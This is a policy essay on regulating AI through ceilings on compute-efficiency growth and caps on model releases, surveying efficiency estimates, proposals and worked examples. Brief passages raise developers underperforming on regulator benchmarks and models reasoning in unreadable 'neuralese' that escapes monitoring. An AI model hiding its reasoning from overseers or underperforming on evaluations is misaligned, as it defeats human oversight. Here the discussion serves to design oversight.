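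score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores, which in the paper were 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models need not have taken the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they did take.

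The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). The index now draws on 41 benchmarks. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On the version of the index that covers only software engineering, the order was reversed, with Fable at 167 and Astra at 164, a difference that a single number cannot capture. The scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. For example, a benchmark counts double if someone splits it into two similar halves.

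For an efficiency ceiling, the bigger problem is that the index contains no information about compute, so it cannot separate better methods from more chips. To do that, Ho and colleagues add data on training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained from extra compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. On the paper's original scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and k averaged 0.168, so a year's gain was equivalent to multiplying effective compute by e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26. The same capability gain means that a developer's efficiency rose 26-fold if its physical compute stayed constant, 6.6-fold if it used four times as much compute, and only 2.6-fold if it used ten times as much.

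Even with compute data, the estimated rate of improvement depends heavily on k. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe. The paper had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. Its central estimate is that efficiency grows 6-fold a year, but the Llama 2 family alone gives 4-fold and the Llama 3.1 family 20-fold. Across the families, the confidence intervals run from 1-fold to 50-fold.

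The index may be more useful for warning that capability growth has sped up. In simulations, it detected a doubling in the pace of growth within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations with no acceleration. That rate is tolerable if an alarm starts an investigation, but not if it triggers a penalty.

### One innovation at two scales

The equation for k and b assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers began to replace for language in 2017.

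To reach a modest level of performance, one that a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At a more demanding level, it needed 29 times as much. The transformer was the same in both comparisons. Its advantage grew because its errors fall faster as compute increases. If errors fall in proportion to F^(−a) with the old method and F^(−c) with the new one, and c is larger than a, the saving grows in proportion to

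F^(1 − a/c)

where F is the compute used with the old method. Extrapolated to the compute of typical notable models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, the saving from switching to transformers is 352-fold.

Suppose an assessor spreads the gain from this single innovation over five years to get an annual rate. The rate is 1.5 times a year when measured at the modest level, 2.0 when measured at the demanding level, and 3.2 when extrapolated. A ceiling of 2.5 times a year would allow or forbid the innovation depending on the scale at which the law requires testing.

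Gundlach and colleagues also tested several smaller changes to the transformer, most of which saved less than half the compute and had about the same effect at every scale they tried. In their reconstruction of progress up to 2023, efficiency grew 3,360-fold, or by a factor of about 2.1 a year. Two changes produced 88 percent of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch to transformers and Chinchilla scaling, which corrected how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data.

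Much of this growth required no new invention, because the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers increased as developers trained larger models. The measured growth rate can therefore depend on the baseline. In a series of modern transformers that differ only in training compute, efficiency grows 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow when measured against an ordinary transformer. A law that used an old baseline could penalise a company that bought more chips but did not improve its algorithms.

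The experiments were small, with models of at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the direction of the effect is more credible than the figure of 352. If the finding holds for newer methods too, a limit on training compute would also slow efficiency gains. Compute caps would then look more effective than Barnett's count of innovations that needed little compute suggested. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists efficiency estimates at several scales among the data researchers still need.

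### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The fastest estimates come from Scher, who used the line-drawing method on language models from 2023 to 2025. Scher measured performance by the score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and took compute figures from Epoch AI. For each performance level, Scher drew a line through the models that had set a new record for low compute. The median slope was a 16-fold efficiency gain per year, and a weighted average was 57-fold.

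The slopes for individual levels ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year. The steepest was for a level that Grok 3 reached first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less compute. When Scher left out Grok 3 and another model that critics considered wasteful, the average fell to 44x but the median stayed at 16x, so the median is the safer figure. Scher's best guess, which also took other evidence into account, was 20x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x.

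Scher measured what the post calls catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to repeat something a model has already done falls. Frontier progress is the growth in capability that better methods would bring if compute stayed constant. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's answers. A government worried about small groups building dangerous models needs the catch-up rate, but a ceiling meant to slow the leading companies should use the frontier rate. The frontier rate is harder to observe because nobody trains a huge model with outdated methods just for comparison.

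Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, made that comparison in a small controlled experiment. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, trained models using different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data alone cut the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes alone cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give. With both combined, compute efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year (range 1.49 to 1.65).

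Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, gave a much higher best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. He estimated that compute efficiency grows about tenfold a year when all training is counted, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. He also said this seems too high because it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not that different.

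Efficiency in running models is a separate quantity. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, or about 3-fold excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this adjusted figure as 3.22-fold for one science benchmark, with a 90 percent interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

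| Source | What it covers | Method | Growth a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Retraining | 1.7 | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | Statistical fit | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, pretraining | Statistical fit | 2.8 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, mostly pretraining | Benchmark index and compute data | 6 | 1–50 |
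| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, pretraining | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 | Not given |
| Scher | Catch-up, mostly pretraining | Lines through the cheapest models | 16 (median) or 57 (average) | 2–200 around a best guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training | Judgement | 10 | 2–50 |
| Patel and Han | Small models, pretraining | Controlled experiment | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
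| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Running open models | Prices, adjusted for hardware | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 |

A ceiling of 0.2 orders of magnitude (1.6-fold) a year would permit all the progress that Patel and Han measured. On Scher's median estimate, it would remove five sixths of the growth in orders of magnitude. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) assumes a doubling every 4.5 months (6.3-fold a year), in which case the ceiling would remove three quarters of it.

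### What counts as an efficiency gain

The estimates in the table cover different parts of development. Perplexity studies cover only pretraining, not post-training such as reinforcement learning. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2025 that teaching models to reason improved results on some benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. Nobody has a reliable annual rate for post-training because developers publish so little about how much compute it uses. An assessor who counts only pretraining compute will also mistake extra compute for greater efficiency. If a developer uses 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and the same again for reinforcement learning, its model will look twice as efficient as it is.

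A law would also have to specify whether better data counts as an efficiency gain. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from training data better suited to the benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions, while Meta's older Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure web content, such as old forum posts, but benchmarks don't test that knowledge.

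The same effect appears in Patel and Han's results. The Pile, a dataset that added patents, legal opinions and program code to web text, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, apparently because their benchmarks use general English questions. The result might have been different on coding tests. Developers who know which tests the regulator uses could choose their data to suit them, and the measured gain would then overstate what the model can do on other tasks.

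Distillation also complicates the measurement. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the performance of the larger BERT with about 3 percent of the training compute. This is a gain of more than thirtyfold only if BERT's own training is excluded. Training DistilBERT required BERT, and the two together took about 103 percent of BERT's compute. Distillation therefore saves training compute for a company copying a rival's model, while a leading company that has to train the large model first mainly gets a model that is cheaper to run.

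Price comparisons combine even more factors. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for the original. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years. The post roughly estimates that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, software tuned to the hardware 2.5, and better data 8. The total decline is 2.5-fold a year, or 1.9-fold without the hardware gains and 1.3-fold from learning algorithms alone.

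The post also warns about double counting. When a company buys more chips, they may spend more time waiting for each other, so that the company uses 40 percent of their theoretical speed instead of 60. If its engineers then get back to 60 percent, they may report a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. Anyone who also counts the new chips at full value will count that improvement twice.

### Telling a factor of 2 from a factor of 3

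After one year, a developer whose efficiency grows 3-fold needs two thirds as much compute for the same result as one whose efficiency grows 2-fold. An assessor who misjudges the compute used in either the old or the new training run by a factor of 1.5 could therefore mistake one growth rate for the other. Outsiders make larger errors. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold growth a year because the public database had the wrong compute for a couple of models.

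A regulator with access to a company's records could remove most of the error in measuring compute, but it would still have to measure performance very precisely. With the average k from the 2025 study, 2-fold and 3-fold growth over a year differ by only 0.07 units of capability, while the ten best models at the time were within about 0.2 units of each other. On the public index, 0.07 units is roughly two points, which is the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The order of those two models reverses when the tests cover only software engineering.

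Measuring over a longer period reduces the error in the estimated annual growth rate. If the measured compute ratio is wrong by a factor of three, true growth of 2-fold a year will look like 6-fold or 0.7-fold a year when measured over one year, and like 2.9-fold or 1.4-fold a year when measured over three. Even three years of data would not reliably distinguish 2-fold from 3-fold annual growth, and the developer would have used the gains long before then.

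Controlled tests are more promising. A regulator could have a company train two sets of models at the same compute levels, one with a fixed reference recipe and one with its current methods, and compare them on a fixed set of benchmarks. Patel and Han's range of 1.49 to 1.65 suggests that such a test could distinguish 2-fold from 3-fold growth, although they expect the true uncertainty to be larger because they tuned only a few training settings.

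But their largest runs used about a hundred-millionth as much compute as a current frontier run. Small tests could miss most of the benefit of a change like the transformer. They could also exaggerate the benefit of carefully filtered data, which Patel and Han suspect matters less to large models. Testing at full scale would avoid both errors, but each comparison would need another frontier training run with the old methods.

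A legal measure could therefore define a precise test by specifying the benchmarks, the reference recipe, the compute levels, and a rule for data, distillation and post-training. Such a test could probably distinguish 2-fold from 3-fold growth, but no published method can do so for a frontier model as a whole. A law that simply limited "compute efficiency" to doubling each year would leave the company and the regulator to argue over which of many defensible numbers to use.

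## Setting a ceiling on efficiency gains

Nobody has drafted a law that limits compute efficiency directly. The closest published ideas are a 2023 target for the growth of training runs and a 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow algorithmic progress. Both leave open most of the questions a legislator would have to settle, starting with why to limit efficiency when chips are much easier to count.

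### Why limit efficiency in particular

Algorithmic progress is harder to reverse than the spread of chips, because a government can confiscate chips but cannot make researchers forget a method. *The Closing Window* rates the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard each would be to reverse. It rates the spread of untracked chips as "difficult" to reverse and algorithmic progress as "almost impossible".

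As training becomes more efficient, a government that bans large training runs has to keep lowering its compute limit, and eventually the banned runs are small enough to hide. *The Closing Window* considers an extreme case in which someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip, and inspecting data centres would achieve nothing. Research into more efficient methods is already hard to detect. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) knows of no technique that could reliably find all the world's clusters of eight H100s, and about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed less hardware than one such cluster.

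New methods also take effect quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a chip factory takes years to build, whereas a better training algorithm can be used in the next pretraining run.

Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, so a threshold fixed at that level would cover many ordinary models while missing efficient ones below it. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) recommends a threshold that adjusts each year to pick out the top percentiles of new models, using several measures besides compute. This works for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, but it doesn't slow AI development because the threshold rises as the field advances.

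### Who gains when efficiency rises

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, in which a given level of performance takes less investment each year, so more people can reach it, from a performance effect, in which a given investment buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first. They define compute efficiency more broadly than usual, because they include cheaper chips. By their figures, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

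Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and that three developers have fixed budgets of 10^27, 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP. Only the largest can build it now. If efficiency grows threefold a year, the middle developer can build it after 4.2 years and the smallest after 8.4. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, they need 11.4 and 22.7 years. By the time the middle developer can build it, the largest developer has 100 times as much effective compute as it had at the start.

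Pilz and colleagues treat the interval between the first developer and the rest as the time society has to prepare. The leader could use that time to build defences, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. An efficiency ceiling lengthens the interval but also slows the leader's work on defensive models. This is worthwhile where attack is inherently easier than defence, as it may be in biology, but less clearly so in computer security. The ceiling does little if the leader publishes its model's weights or someone steals them, because others can then use the model without repeating the training.

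### Plan A's preference for compute

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario for how governments should handle superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, it would otherwise arrive in 2030. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo described the aim as AI research at a regular pace, with some progress every year but no explosion.

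Plan A tries to slow only algorithmic progress and leaves training compute growing at roughly its old rate. The largest training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 over the nine years to 2035, a factor of about 4.6 a year. That is close to the four- to fivefold annual growth between 2010 and 2024 that Epoch AI estimates in *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, argues for relying on compute for progress because compute is easier to restrict than algorithms. Inspectors can watch chips and guards can protect them, so progress that comes from chips mostly stays with the countries in the agreement, while progress that comes from algorithms leaks to covert projects. The post estimates that if all research were public and half of progress came from algorithms and data, covert projects could use 38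 percent of total progress. This estimate is based on leaks of about two thirds of the algorithmic progress but only a tenth of the trained weights.

Some algorithmic progress is harder to copy than the rest. A short paper can describe a new architecture but can't contain a huge library of reinforcement learning tasks, and a method that helps only in enormous training runs is useless to a small covert project. Plan A would steer companies towards the kinds of progress that spread slowly. A ceiling that treated all efficiency gains alike would not favor those kinds, although a law could count easily copied methods more heavily against the ceiling.

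### What the ceiling applies to

A ceiling could apply to the best method a company knows or only to the methods it uses in large training runs. A ceiling on known methods would make some discoveries illegal, and a company could comply only by doing less research or hiding the results. Under a ceiling on methods in use, the recipe for a new large training run could be at most, say, 1.5 times as efficient as the best one permitted a year earlier. Plan A takes this second approach. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, the plan lets companies look for new algorithms but requires them to publish what they find, and an international consortium decides which algorithms are too dangerous to implement. The drawback is a growing overhang of unused methods.

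A ceiling on use also needs an exemption for small runs, because researchers have to train some models with a new method to learn how efficient it is. But small runs can mislead them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* found that compute-dependent innovations made small models worse than the baseline and only matched it as the models grew. A company could therefore honestly report no gain from a method that later turned out to save a lot of compute at full scale.

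The law also has to say whether the ceiling applies to each company or to the whole field. If every company could improve only 1.5-fold a year on its own past efficiency, the present ranking would be locked in. A company with methods a ninth as efficient as the leader's would need 5.4 years to reach the leader's current level, even if those methods were public. A field-wide ceiling would set the same limit for every company. Followers could then catch up quickly, which is fairer to them but does nothing to slow the access effect below the limit. The limit should follow a schedule published in advance. If it tracked the best company's actual efficiency, one company's gain would raise everyone's limit.

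A ceiling on efficiency gains requires separate decisions about training a model and running it (inference). Training is the easier target, because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window*. But a ceiling on training efficiency alone misses some important gains. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that longer reasoning, or sampling many answers and keeping the best, can change a model's risks without further training. If a company made its model ten times cheaper to run, customers could buy ten times as much reasoning for the same money.

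Capping inference efficiency as well would make every existing AI service more expensive than it needs to be. A narrower rule could limit only the compute a company uses to run models for its own research, where more efficient inference speeds up work on the next model. Customers could still pay for longer reasoning, so a legislator who mainly fears misuse by customers would need a different rule.

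The last choice is between capping efficiency itself and letting it rise while reducing the compute a company may use. If A is efficiency, C is the physical compute of one training run and t is the number of years since the law took effect, a direct ceiling of 1.5-fold a year is

A(t) ≤ A₀ × 1.5^t

where A₀ is the efficiency at the start. A shrinking allowance is

C(t) ≤ L(t) / A(t)

where L(t) is the effective compute that the law permits in a run that year. When efficiency doubles, the permitted run halves, unless L has risen in the meantime.

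The allowance has a large practical advantage because it never makes a discovery illegal. A company can adopt any method as long as it starts a smaller run, and it controls the size of its runs. Inspectors can count C, but they still need an estimate of A, and the company gains by understating it. If the company reports a twofold improvement when the real improvement is threefold, its run will be 1.5 times too large.

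The two designs also affect the value of research differently. A direct ceiling makes a method that would exceed the limit worth little until the limit rises. Under an allowance, the company still has some reason to look for such a method, because it would make the run cheaper, though it wouldn't make the model more capable. The allowance is technically a limit on compute that the government adjusts according to an output.

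### The 0.2 OOMs/year target

The best-known numerical proposal is of this adjustable kind, although its name does not make that clear. Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, proposed that humanity keep the growth of machine-learning training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year from 2020 to 2050. Nardo based the idea on the goal of limiting global warming to 2°C, a simple number that people with different motives and policies could rally around. Nardo therefore did not justify the figure, which came from the researcher Jaime Sevilla, or propose a way to enforce it.

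Nardo's preferred measure is the effective training footprint. It starts from the FLOP used to train a model, including the FLOP used to train any earlier model the developer built on. If a major innovation divides the FLOP needed for a given score by r, the footprint of every model that uses it is multiplied by r. The footprint is therefore C × A, or effective compute. A developer under this target could make its methods ten times as efficient in a year, but would then have to shrink its training runs to match.

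*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* calls its list of rules incomplete, and the definition does leave some gaps. The definition counts only major innovations, although many small ones can multiply into a large gain. It does not mention better data, which produced most of the improvement in Patel and Han's experiment. It adds up the compute of models that a developer combines, but has no rule for a model trained on another model's answers.

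Nardo set the starting point at 10^24 FLOP in 2022, which gives limits of 10^25 in 2027, 10^26 in 2032 and 10^27 in 2037. Under these limits, GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have come out in March 2029 instead of March 2023. Nardo chose a date in the past because, if the starting point were the day of the negotiations, anyone who wanted a looser limit would gain by delaying them.

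In the post's comments, one reader objected that every company without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029. Someone replied that nuclear non-proliferation worked even though some countries already had the bomb. The first reader answered that those countries could enforce the arrangement, whereas GPT-4 gave OpenAI no such power. Another reader preferred a moratorium until researchers understood AI better, and pointed out that climate targets do not include a fixed temperature rise per decade.

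The 2022 starting point would be unworkable today. Even before any adjustment for efficiency, current frontier runs use as much physical compute as the schedule allows in 2037. If efficiency has tripled every year since 2022, it has risen 81-fold, so the 2026 limit of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP allows only about 8 × 10^22 FLOP of physical compute, less than a ten-thousandth of what a current frontier run uses. A new schedule would have to start near the present frontier, even though companies might rush to raise that frontier before the law took effect.

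A commenter also recommended a limit that rises slightly faster than Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, so that unused computing power would not accumulate. Another reader replied that 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a doubling every 18 months, already met this condition. That is true only if efficiency does not improve. When the footprint includes efficiency gains, the permitted physical compute can fall while chips keep improving, and unused capacity then grows.

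### A basket of benchmarks

Someone would have to determine r for each innovation. One reader suggested limiting measured capability, by capping the average yearly improvement on a basket of leading benchmarks at a certain percentage. This would cover gains from faster algorithms and fine-tuning as well as extra compute. A reply proposed limiting training compute directly and using the basket to measure algorithmic improvement, as economists measure inflation, and adjust the limit accordingly.

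A consumer price index tracks what a fixed basket of goods costs. The equivalent for AI would track how much compute it takes to reach fixed scores on a set of tests. Suppose the basket has three tests, and over a year the compute needed for the chosen scores falls by factors of 2, 3 and 6. The geometric mean is

(2 × 3 × 6)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3

so the regulator would record a 3.3-fold efficiency gain and divide the compute allowance by 3.3. Anyone who looked at only one of the tests would get a number between 2 and 6.

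A regulator would have to replace tests as models master them, just as statisticians replace goods in a price index as people's spending changes. It could run the old and new baskets of tests side by side for a year to link the two series. The person who proposed the basket also saw that developers would expand into fields it did not cover. The suggested remedy was to test existing large models in each new field and use their scores as the starting point.

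The comparison with inflation is imperfect because shops do not set their prices to influence the index, whereas an AI developer whose allowance depends on the basket of tests has a strong incentive to perform badly on it. The developer has the same incentive under the original version, which limits scores. A regulator would therefore have to run the tests itself and keep some of them secret.

### Two worked examples

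The first example uses a direct ceiling. Physical compute grows fourfold a year, the lower end of Epoch AI's historical range, and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. A ceiling of 1.5 reduces this to sixfold. The time until effective compute has grown a thousandfold is

T = ln 1000 / ln (c × a)

where c and a are the annual growth factors of compute and efficiency. The ceiling extends T from 2.8 years to 3.9.

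| Compute growth a year | Efficiency growth a year | Effective growth a year | Years to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 12 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 6.3 |

The ceiling halves the annual growth factor of effective compute but adds only about 13 months. Even a complete freeze on efficiency (third row) does not double the time, because compute keeps growing. If companies responded to the ceiling by expanding their compute eightfold a year instead of fourfold, they would cancel its effect. The ceiling has much more effect when compute grows slowly, adding 2.4 years if compute grows twofold a year.

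The table treats the two growth rates as independent, which probably exaggerates that last figure. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), efficiency depends on the compute X that developers spend on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

Here β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises, and λ reflects how much additional experiments help. In the long run, the rate of efficiency growth is proportional to the rate of compute growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency triples when compute quadruples, it grows only about 1.7-fold when compute doubles. A ceiling of 1.5 would then add about nine months, because most of the slowdown already comes from the shortage of compute. The model leaves out research labour, so it excludes by assumption the case in which AI researchers speed up progress on a fixed number of chips. The ceiling would matter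 much more in that case.

The second example uses Nardo's target with a starting point of 10^27 FLOP today. Effective compute may grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 1.58, while efficiency again grows threefold. The physical compute of the largest permitted run then changes each year by a factor of

1.58 / 3 ≈ 0.53

The limit has to fall by almost half every year. It is about 4 × 10^25 FLOP after five years and about 1.7 × 10^24 after ten, less than a five-hundredth of its starting value. A thousandfold rise in effective compute would take 15 years.

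The result depends heavily on the measured rate of efficiency growth. Training runs could stay the same size at the 1.57-fold rate from Patel and Han's experiment, but they would have to shrink by nine tenths every year at Scher's median of 16-fold. If a government adopted this target, whoever measures efficiency would in effect set the size of every frontier training run.

Those smaller runs would also free many chips. A company could use them to serve customers and to run more experiments, which would raise efficiency and shrink the next year's runs further. The company would still meet the target, which limits the product of efficiency and run size. But the same model would need less and less hardware, which would worsen the access effect. A shrinking allowance therefore restrains the companies that obey it but makes it easier for others to build the same models in secret.

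### Objections and replies

A limit on the methods developers use answers most of the objection that researchers cannot schedule or unlearn discoveries. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* raises a version of the objection that is harder to answer. Many of the biggest gains come from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. By their projection, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 (3.5-fold a year), but would have risen only 155-fold (1.9-fold a year) if developers had stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

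Larger runs make such methods easier to find. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might now be a hundred times as efficient as the older LSTM, and someone would notice. Attempts to hold back algorithmic progress while compute grows, as in Plan A, should therefore work less well than their designers hope. Forethought has evidence mostly about pretraining. It suspects that reinforcement learning for reasoning also works better at scale, but has no conclusive data.

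A ceiling on the use of efficiency gains can work even if researchers keep discovering them, unlike a plan that relies on discouraging discovery. The law would still have to require comparing training recipes at the size of the planned run and against a modern baseline. Otherwise, a company could exceed the ceiling just by training a larger model.

Companies would also have a reason to keep discoveries secret, since a regulator cannot count a method it doesn't know about. They already publish little. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy has one benefit for public safety, since it slows the access effect.

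Plan A, at the other extreme, would make all training code and algorithms public. *Five counterintuitive insights* predicts that this would weaken the profit motive for innovation, because competitors could quickly copy whatever a company found. Some incentive to innovate would remain, since researchers enjoy the work and better models enlarge the whole market. Full publication would also help covert projects, which could use 38 percent of total progress by the post's estimate. They could use only about 7 percent if auditors worked in long-term isolation and algorithms stayed secret, but the public would then learn next to nothing about the safety of the models.

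One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance and make sharing it a serious crime. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but he was open to them given enough political support and a way to limit the harm. An efficiency ceiling requires neither such restrictions nor public disclosure. Companies could register new methods confidentially with the regulator, which would need to know about them but would have no reason to publish them.

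The most obvious drawback of a ceiling is that it wastes chips and electricity. In the first worked example, effective compute reaches a thousand times its starting level either way, but under the ceiling the final training run takes 4.4 times as much physical compute. The company has to buy the extra chips and electricity while better methods go unused. A shrinking allowance avoids this waste because companies may use their best methods and train smaller models.

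Developers could use some of the extra compute to run safer but less efficient methods. *Five counterintuitive insights* calls the efficiency a developer can give up for a safer method the "payable safety tax". Its main example is how models reason. Current models write out much of their reasoning in words, which people and other models can monitor. A model that reasoned in its own internal numbers, sometimes called neuralese, might be more efficient, but nobody could read its reasoning. In a race, a company that refuses to use neuralese falls behind. If an agreement bans neuralese for everyone, companies can keep the readable method and make up the difference with more compute.

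Suppose a company discovers a method that triples efficiency, and readable reasoning would halve it. Combining the two gives a gain of 1.5, exactly what the direct ceiling permits, so the company can adopt the safer method without falling below the limit. Under a shrinking allowance, a recipe with half the efficiency is allowed twice the compute. The company then spends more money but loses no capability by choosing the safer method, whether or not it has made a discovery. Neither design requires the safer method, however. A company could instead give up efficiency by skipping expensive data preparation, so the law would have to ban the dangerous methods separately.

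Substitution is the more serious problem for a direct ceiling. The first example showed that companies could cancel the ceiling completely by doubling the annual growth factor of compute. It is doubtful that they could do this, since fourfold annual growth already far outpaces improvements in chips. Epoch AI estimates that moving data between chips will limit training runs beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP and that communication delays will stop them at about 2 × 10^31, unless developers find ways round both. At fourfold growth, training runs would go from 10^27 FLOP to the lower figure in a little over two years. A ceiling would constrain companies more after that, because they would have trouble adding enough compute to offset it. Plan A's target of 10^32 FLOP lies beyond both limits.

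A law could close the loophole by capping compute as well, but then a government might not need the efficiency ceiling. If most gains depend on scale, as Forethought suspects, a firm limit on training runs would hold back algorithms too. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* goes further and leans towards reversing Plan A, at least initially, by stopping hardware growth and letting capability rise slowly through software. This is because a build-up of compute would make an intelligence explosion faster if the agreement collapsed. In Plan A, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. From this, the post calculates that an explosion after a collapse in 2033 would be 25 times faster than without the build-up, and one after a collapse in 2040 about 600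 times faster.

The reversed plan leaves much less room for a safety tax and lets more methods leak, and the post leaves open which version is safer. The answer depends on how long the agreement is likely to last. The longer it lasts, the more a government gains from spare compute and readable reasoning. If it is likely to fail within a few years, the stock of chips is the greater danger, and a ceiling on efficiency that lets hardware keep growing would increase that danger.

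## Setting a cap on how often models are released

With a cap on releases, the regulator doesn't have to measure compute efficiency. Companies announce their new models, so anyone can count the weeks between releases. But the law would have to define which releases count, and a company can train and use better models without releasing them.

### What counts as a release

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a restricted group of organisations. They are the same model with different safeguards, so they would be two releases under a law that caps products but only one under a law that caps sets of weights. OpenAI launched three GPT-5.1 models on 12 November 2025 and two more a week later, which could count as anything from one release to five.

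The simplest rule would count only new base models, which are the product of a new pretraining run. But it would miss the large gains in capability that developers also get from later training, such as the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason. A company could keep improving one base model in this way without using up any of its allowed releases.

A capability test would also apply to updates. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong with the most detailed proposal for a release cap so far, counts the first public deployment of a model that exceeds an agreed capability or compute threshold, but not minor updates and patches. A fixed threshold would eventually cover almost every model, because small, cheap models keep reaching levels that only frontier models reached before. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that even a regulator with the power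 to update such criteria may find it hard to do so.

A relative threshold would stay useful for longer. For example, a model could count toward the cap if it scores at least three points higher on a capability index than the company's last counted release. If models were compared with the latest update instead, a company could raise its score without limit in two-point steps that never counted.

Another choice is whether a model counts as released before it is available to the public. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before the public got a model of that class. If any access outside the company counts, a developer that gives security teams early access uses up its release. If only general availability counts, a developer could sell a "preview" to thousands of companies without using up its release. A workable rule might exempt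 previews for a short list of named organisations that use the model for defensive security work.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, and anyone can train the model further and publish the result. Counting that result towards the original developer's cap would penalise it for other people's work, but ignoring it would let the developer publish upgrades through a friendly firm.

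Any definition based on models leaves out some of what makes an AI system more capable. A deployed system has roughly six layers: pretraining, post-training, the compute spent on each answer, the harness (software that lets the model edit files, run programs and check results), the context (the instructions and documents supplied with a task), and outside services built for AI agents. Pretraining and post-training produce the model, and a release cap restricts only those two. A freeze on data centres also restricts the compute spent on each answer, but not the other three layers.

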